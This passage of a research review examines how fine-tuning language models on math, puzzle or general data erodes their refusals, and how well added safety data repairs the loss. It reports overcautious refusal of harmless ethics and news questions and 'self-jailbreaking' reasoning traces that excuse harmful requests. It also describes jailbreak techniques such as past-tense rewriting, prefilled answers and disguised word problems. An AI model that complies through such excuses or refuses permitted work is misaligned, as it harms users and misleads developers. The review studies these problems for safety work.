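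Qi and colleagues tested whether safety examples could prevent the damage from Alpaca by adding some to their filtered version and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mix. Alpaca alone had raised harmful compliance from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples, the rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. These three rates differ by no more than sampling error, so adding more than 250 examples had no clear benefit. Even 1,000 examples made up only about 2% of the mix.

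The added examples came from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), whose set of 2,483 requests with safe answers is a standard source for such experiments. Some of the requests are harmless and get a normal helpful answer, so 1,000 examples from the set include fewer than 1,000 refusals.

### Fifty safety examples among a thousand problems

Yong and Bach got a much larger effect from far fewer examples. They retrained s1.1-7B's base model on the same 1,000 science and puzzle problems plus 50 examples from STAR-1, a safety dataset whose reasoning traces apply AI companies' usage policies. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests, whereas s1.1-7B had fulfilled at least 60% on StrongREJECT. Its accuracy on MATH-500 and on graduate-level science questions did not fall.

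The experiment added fifty examples and kept all the original problems, so training on less reasoning data can't explain the result. The fifty examples are all about safety and add very little variety.

The repair did not remove self-jailbreaking. About 37% of the new model's safe answers still followed a trace that made an excuse for the request. The model was less compliant overall, so it usually refused even after writing the excuse.

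Two differences may explain why 50 examples did more here than 1,000 did in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 50 examples made up nearly 5% of the training data, compared with 2% for the 1,000. They also had reasoning traces, like the other training examples, so they showed the model how to refuse in the format it was learning. No one has varied the share and the format separately.

### Which safety examples help most

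In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) varied the number of safety examples while keeping the amount of ordinary training data fixed. They trained LLaMA 2 7B with LoRA for three passes over 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 examples from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* set.

They sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, then added 50 of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked best. Harmless requests with helpful answers from the same dataset worked less well, which is some evidence that refusals matter more than extra variety. But the mix already had 20,000 harmless examples, so 50 more could hardly change it.

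Their "behaviour-aware" sampling therefore uses only refusals of harmful requests and takes equal numbers from each category of harm. The table compares it with random sampling. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the last two columns show the share of unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests from another benchmark, SALAD-Bench.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, behaviour-aware | Unsafe, random | Unsafe, behaviour-aware |
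|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | – | about 58% | – |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selecting safety examples carefully helped most when there were around 100 to 150 of them. With 500 or more, random sampling did nearly as well. The number of safety examples mattered much more than how they were chosen, although models trained on more of them also refused more harmless requests.

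(The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% more data. The matching result in its tables used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.)

The main model appears to be the base version of LLaMA 2, so these results may show how well a model learns to refuse rather than how well it keeps refusals it already had. Pham and colleagues also ran smaller tests on chat-trained models. In Llama 3 Instruct, going from 50 to 100 random safety examples lowered the harm score from 1.28 to 0.83. None of these experiments used math as the main training data.

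### Safety data that the model writes itself

*GR-SAP* does test safety examples in math training. The developers of most open models don't release their safety data, so Fang and colleagues had each model generate a substitute:

1. The model writes requests on chosen safety topics and answers them.
2. Filters remove unusual text, near-duplicates and requests that are off topic.
3. A second model flags unsafe answers, and a revision step replaces them with safe ones.
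4. The final training set is 90% task data and 10% safety data. Where possible, half of the safety data consists of revised answers.

With a budget of 10,000 examples, 1,000 safety examples replace some of the math, leaving 9,000 math problems. Fang and colleagues also tried two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, in the same proportion. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after training on GSM8K, averaged over four sets of requests and three runs.

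| Safety data (10% of the mix) | OLMo 2 7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 50.6 |
| Aegis | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| BeaverTails | 7.6 | 36.8 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Self-generated | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

The three safety mixes contain the same amount of math, yet Llama's rate ranges from 0.4% to 36.8%. The difference must therefore come from what the other examples taught the model, not from the 10% cut in math. Calling a dataset "safety data" doesn't ensure that it protects refusal. Adding BeaverTails was far worse than adding no safety data in three of the four models, probably because some of its answers are poor examples of safe behaviour.

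The self-generated data had little effect on math accuracy in most models. With it, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 65.2% to 65.3%, while Mistral's fell from 55.8% to 53.7%.

The experiment also suggests that rehearsal alone does little. Llama's average unsafe rate across all five tasks was 6.3% with no safety data and 5.9% with the raw self-generated data, in which the model practises its own answers to safety-related requests. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and revising them lowered it to 0.6%. Nearly all the benefit came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously answered, so *GR-SAP* may be better described as extra safety training than as preservation of old refusals.

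### Copying refusals or matching the original model

Rehearsal worked better in a different form. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples to each 5,000-example task, 350 of them refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones. They trained one version of the model to imitate these answers and another only to match the original model's scores for each possible next token in them, a method called distillation.

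The table shows averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests in XSTest that the model refuses.

| Training | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
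| Imitation | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. This worked well for Llama, but Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Imitation made both models much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

In a control run, the 500 added examples took up the same places in the batches, but Llama did not learn from them and still ended at 41.7% harmful compliance. The protection therefore came from what the models learned from the examples. Most of the examples were refusals, so this result doesn't show that rehearsal with harmless data would work.

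### When more safety data stops helping

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. When Fang and colleagues raised the safety share from 10% to 30% in GSM8K training, Llama's unsafe rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9% to 8.1%. They suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise. Another possible explanation is that there weren't enough revised refusals to fill the larger share. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, so a smaller proportion of the safety examples may have been revised ones.

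*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GSM8K mixed with Aegis. A few safety examples greatly reduced harmful compliance, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper attributes this increase to the model overfitting to examples that covered too few kinds of risk.

Safety data with narrow coverage can also leave gaps. In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), safety data brought harmful compliance close to zero when attackers asked for text or code, but compliance stayed high in most models when attackers asked them to classify or translate a harmful passage.

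The clearest failure of general safety data comes from Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 examples of good advice that would be bad in another context. For instance, keeping research data helps other scientists reproduce a result, but an app that keeps its users' personal data may violate their privacy. After training, the share of bad answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

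Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce the problem, even when they outnumbered the original training data four to one. The 2,483 examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* did not solve it either. But 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to about its original level.

This setting differs greatly from math training. The test measures bad advice on ordinary questions, not compliance with harmful requests. Bakman and colleagues also designed the training and test questions to resemble each other. They found that the model's hidden states were similar for both kinds of question, so training shifted its responses to both. A typical harmful request looks nothing like a math problem, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect math training to change how the model responds to one.

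Harmful requests disguised as word problems are a closer match. The safety examples that Lyu and colleagues added to GSM8K training stopped nearly all compliance with plain harmful requests, but not with disguised ones. By analogy with the privacy result, adding a few refusals of disguised requests might stop that compliance too.

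## How widely the safety loss spreads

Training a model on one narrow subject can weaken its refusals of unrelated requests. On three separate tests, for example, models trained on logic puzzles about invented creatures became more willing, on average, to help with crime. Training on harmless data can also change behaviour that a test of harmful requests would not detect, such as whether a model repeats private information or answers an ordinary question about the news.

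A safety loss can be broad in three ways. The model may start to fulfil more categories of harmful request, do worse on other kinds of safety test, or lose other safe behaviours, such as protecting privacy and treating people fairly. There is some evidence on each, but none of it shows that math-only data cause a narrower or wider loss than mixed data.

### Categories of harmful request

When a model's compliance rate is very high, the safety loss must be broad. In tests by Yong and Bach, s1.1-7B, trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems, fulfilled 80.2% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, leaving 62 unfulfilled. If the benchmark's six categories are about the same size, at roughly 52 requests each, the model can't have consistently refused requests in more than one of them.

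When a model fulfills a smaller share of harmful requests, those requests can be concentrated in far fewer categories. The Qwen2.5-3B model that Zhu and colleagues trained on mixed traces fulfilled 61 of 300 HEx-PHI requests, which came from ten categories of 30. Those 61 could be spread evenly over all ten categories or fall almost entirely in two.

Yong and Bach also charted how often models made excuses for harmful requests (self-jailbreaking) in each StrongREJECT category, and found that they did so across the categories. But the chart shows how often models made excuses, not how often they stopped refusing, and it doesn't compare training data.

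The loss might be broad in models that write reasoning traces because the same excuse can fit different kinds of requests. "Maybe it's for a story" fits a request about drugs as well as one about fraud. Yong and Bach sorted the excuses into six types, including fiction, education and legal exceptions. Every type raised the model's internal compliance score (by 2.6 to 4.4) and lowered its perceived-harm score (by 1.9 to 4.1).

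Models that answer without a reasoning trace may lose refusals less evenly. Qi and colleagues found this after training on Alpaca and Dolly, which are general datasets, so broad training data can cause an uneven loss.

### Other tests of harmful compliance

Yan and colleagues gave the same fine-tuned models three sets of harmful requests: 300 from HEx-PHI, 200 from HarmBench and 52 from AgentHarm. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, after training on GSM8K word problems and on PrOntoQA, the puzzles about invented creatures.

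| Model | GSM8K, HEx-PHI | GSM8K, HarmBench | GSM8K, AgentHarm | PrOntoQA, HEx-PHI | PrOntoQA, HarmBench | PrOntoQA, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +14.1 | +15.4 | +11.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | +5.8 | +10.6 | +7.7 | +7.2 | +22.2 | +27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +3.0 | +7.8 | +7.1 | +3.0 | +9.8 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | +6.0 | 0.0 | −5.1 | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| Average | +6.5 | +5.6 | +3.9 | +5.8 | +10.3 | +10.9 |

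The average across models rises on all three tests for both datasets, so the loss isn't limited to one set of requests. Individual models are less consistent. For example, after training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B had the largest rise on HEx-PHI but one of the smallest on HarmBench. The loss could be limited to certain categories, since the two tests cover different topics (HEx-PHI includes financial advice and political campaigning, while HarmBench includes chemical weapons and copyright). The pattern could also be due to chance. Qwen3-4B rose 8.7 points on one test and 2.9 on the other, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points.

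The AgentHarm results are the noisiest because each request is worth 1.9 points. Phi-3.5-Mini's rise of 7.7 points after GSM8K represents only four requests. At a rate of 25%, the change between two runs on 52 separate requests has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so Phi-3.5-Mini's rise after PrOntoQA is the only one in those columns that clearly stands out from the noise. The other averages on AgentHarm were −1.4 points for bare calculations (MATH401), +1.1 for MATH500 and +4.9 for the common-sense questions in StrategyQA.

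AgentHarm's developers built it to test models that carry out tasks with tools, but Yan and colleagues used only its chat requests, so these results don't show how models behave as agents. One request is for help sharing a leaked photo on several social networks. A model that explains how to do this in a chat might or might not do it if given access to the accounts.

Switching on the reasoning trace also raised compliance on AgentHarm by 4 to 15 points in all four Qwen3 models that Yan and colleagues tested. Compliance also rose in all four models on HEx-PHI and HarmBench. None of the AgentHarm gaps would be convincing alone, but the consistent increase across all twelve comparisons is.

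Yong and Bach tested whether a repair spreads as widely as the safety loss, using a version of s1.1-7B trained with 50 extra safety examples. They added attacks to the StrongREJECT requests, such as rewriting them in the past tense or writing the start of the model's answer, and also used WildJailbreak, a large collection of disguised requests.

| Test | s1.1-7B | Repaired s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
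| Plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% |
| Past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% |
| Answer started for the model | 92.1% | 14.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The repair also worked against attacks that were not in its training data, though less completely. A developer who tested only plain requests would overestimate how much of the refusal behaviour had come back.

### Safety knowledge

A model may correctly identify something as dangerous and still help with it. SafetyBench tests this ability to identify danger separately from refusal, using multiple-choice questions in seven categories. In runs by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 57.9% after training on mixed traces, but only to 66.6% after training on MetaMathQA, the math-only corpus. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 79.5% to 76.5% after training on the mixed traces.

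The mixed corpus did more damage than the math-only one on this test, as it had on harmful requests. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the earlier one, because the answer formats differ and each corpus was used for only one training run.

The lower scores seem more likely to reflect a change in how the model approaches safety questions than a loss of safety-related knowledge, which is how Zhu and colleagues interpret them. In their experiments, a linear probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy after training. The versions trained with a penalty on movement along the safety direction scored 69.6% and 79.4%, about the same as before training, although the penalty adds no facts about safety. It would be surprising if limiting movement along one direction in each of a few layers could protect a whole body of knowledge.

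Compliance with harmful requests and accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions can also move in different directions. Gemma 3 4B fulfilled fewer than half as many harmful requests after training on mixed-domain traces, yet Zhu and colleagues describe its safety changes as mixed, which implies that its SafetyBench score fell.

### An audit of six behaviours

Kini and colleagues looked well beyond harmful requests. They compared released reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size on six behaviours, judging only the final answers and not the traces:

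- Safety: refusing adversarial requests. They tested this only on distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's traces.
- Toxicity: the model continues 1,200 offensive openings, and an automatic scorer rates the text.
- Stereotyping: the model agrees or disagrees with statements such as "Rich people are smelly".
- Ethics: the model labels everyday actions "wrong" or "not wrong".
- Knowledge limits: the model answers news questions from 2023, which it should attempt, and from late 2025, after its training data end, where declining is better.
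- Privacy: the prompt contains personal details of five people and then asks for one of them. Some versions first show three examples of declining, others three examples of disclosing.

The audit groups the reasoning models by training route: SFT on traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation. The table gives average rates, in percent, for most of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Chat models | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
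|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity when told to avoid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyping when told to ignore content policies | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusal of late-2025 news questions | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| Private details leaked after examples of declining | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

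Each route made different behaviours worse. Compared with chat models, distilled models were hardly more toxic and leaked fewer private details, but they were more likely to agree with stereotypes and to answer questions about events they couldn't know about. A developer who checked only toxicity would have missed most of these changes.

The averages are less reliable for ranking the routes, because the chat average pools five models whose toxicity ranges from 8.1% to 32.6%, and the routes have different counterparts among them. Reinforcement learning appears to raise toxicity less than SFT does when the averages are compared, but more when each model is compared with its own counterpart. By the second comparison, reinforcement learning models were 21.7 points more toxic on average, and SFT models were 18.0 points more toxic.

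The high stereotyping rate for reinforcement learning comes almost entirely from one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, at 43.0%. The other two models were at 0.0% and 0.2%. The rise under prompts to ignore content policies is better supported because it appeared in all three.

The distinction between SFT and distillation is also doubtful, because Yong and Bach list both s1.1 and DeepSeek's distilled models as products of SFT. The gap between 41.9% and 20.3% toxicity must then come from the data, the starting models or the amount of training rather than the method.

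### Following the prompt less closely

The three s1.1 models in the SFT group seem to have become less responsive to instructions in general. Their toxicity was about the same whether or not the prompt told them to avoid offensive content (40.9% and 41.9%). When the prompt demanded offensive text, s1.1-7B was less toxic than its chat counterpart (47.2% compared with 57.4%).

Privacy follows the same pattern. When the prompt included three examples of declining, the chat counterpart of s1.1-7B leaked 9.9% of personal details, while s1.1-7B leaked 84.7%. Without examples, the chat models leaked 86.3% on average, so s1.1-7B lost the ability to pick up a rule from the prompt rather than a firm habit of protecting privacy.

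A lower leak rate isn't always an improvement. After seeing three examples of disclosure, the smallest distilled model leaked 40.0% of the details and refused 7.4% of the requests. In the remaining cases, about half, it did neither, which looks more like failing at the task than protecting the details.

### Refusing harmless questions

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more as well as less. s1.1-7B fulfilled most harmful requests in Yong and Bach's tests, but in the audit it refused 72.3% of harmless ethics questions and 85.0% of news questions from 2023. Its chat counterpart refused 0.0% and 7.7%, respectively. Training seems to have made the model worse at separating requests it should refuse from those it should answer, and a test with only harmful requests would miss the added refusals.

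The ethics figures probably exaggerate this. The smallest s1.1 model refused every short ethics question when the prompt had no examples, and none after five examples. Five examples are unlikely to remove moral objections, but they might help a model that hadn't understood the required answer format. Instructions to be immoral also barely changed s1.1-7B's refusal rate, which was 72.1% with them.

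The scoring has problems even for ordinary models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 1.1% of the questions, but its accuracy was 26.4% on a task where guessing should give about 50%. At least some of the responses counted as failures likely did not give a verdict in the expected form.

Training on harmless data doesn't always make models refuse more harmless requests. The models in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study refused slightly fewer after such training. The difference may be due to the s1.1 models themselves. The smallest one's accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics test fell from 49.8% to 42.4%, so its training may have damaged its abilities more generally.

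### Output drift as a warning sign

Kini and colleagues propose KL divergence as a sign that a model needs more safety testing. They calculated it between each reasoning model and its chat counterpart, summing over all the tokens in an answer. If each token contributes 0.5, a 10-token answer has a divergence of 5 and a 600-token answer has a divergence of 300.

They measured this for three reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters.

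| Prompts | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294.3 |
| Ethics questions | 19.3 | 26.6 | 409.6 |
| Offensive openings | 345.7 | 357.4 | 474.2 |

The s1.1 model drifted furthest on every kind of prompt, had the highest toxicity, and refused the most harmless questions, as the proposal predicts. But the comparison covers only three models, and two of them behave almost identically.

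Within a single model, greater divergence does not predict a greater change in behavior. DeepScaleR's divergence was 18 times as large on the offensive openings as on the ethics questions. But its toxicity rose by only 12 points, while its refusal of harmless ethics questions rose by 46. Response length probably explains much of this, since the toxicity prompts ask for about 150 words and the ethics questions for one or two.

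Divergence also doesn't show whether a change made a model worse or better. Ordinary chat training moved the base model by 13.4 on the news questions, further than DeepScaleR's later training did. Divergence correlated weakly with harmful compliance in Yan and colleagues' runs as well, so it may help in deciding which models to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

### Math, code and mixed data in the audit

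Among the audited models, DeepScaleR trained on math, DeepCoder on code, and the s1.1 models on a small mixed set that includes science and puzzle problems. Kini and colleagues don't describe the training data for DeepSeek's distilled models or the Qwen3 reasoning models. The most useful comparison is among the smallest models, because they all have the same chat counterpart in the audit. The rates are in percent.

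| Behaviour | Chat model | s1.1 (mixed) | R1-Distill-Qwen | DeepScaleR (math) | DeepCoder (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 11.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Toxicity when told to avoid it | 10.5 | 41.3 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Stereotyping | 16.0 | 15.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 | – |
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.0 | 100.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 | – |
| Refusal of late-2025 news questions | 29.1 | 57.4 | 13.5 | 13.9 | – |
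| Private details leaked after examples of declining | 42.2 | 88.0 | 4.6 | 6.4 | – |

The math model, DeepScaleR, and the code model, DeepCoder, are almost equally toxic. Both were trained from R1-Distill-Qwen, not from the chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen was already just as toxic, and reinforcement learning on math or code changed its toxicity by less than one point. These results therefore don't support Kini and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning itself raises toxicity, whatever the subject.

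In the other rows, the math-trained DeepScaleR also scores close to R1-Distill-Qwen on every behaviour, so most of what the audit attributes to reinforcement learning at this size came from the earlier distillation. This agrees with the evidence that reinforcement learning changes refusals little in either direction.

It also means the audit can't separate the effects of math-only and mixed training. The mixed s1.1 model did worse than the math model on toxicity, privacy and harmless refusals, and better on stereotyping. But it was trained by SFT on 1,000 traces, while the math model had a long history of distillation before its math training. The code model can't resolve this either, because its results at this size cover only toxicity.

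### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained matched models on math, code and mixed data and then compared the safety losses category by category. Nor did any give a fine-tuned model tools and test whether it would carry out a harmful task.

Cao and colleagues have already trained some of the models needed for the category comparison. In their experiments, OLMo-2-13B lost refusals to a similar extent whether it was trained on GSM8K or Alpaca, with the same number of examples and training steps. Sorting the two models' answers by topic would show whether the math-trained model complied with fewer kinds of harmful request.

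Their 288 test requests are enough to detect only large differences, though. If the requests fall into seven categories of about 40, a rate near 25% in one category has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Distinguishing 20% from 30% would take roughly 150 requests in that category, five times as many as HEx-PHI has per category.
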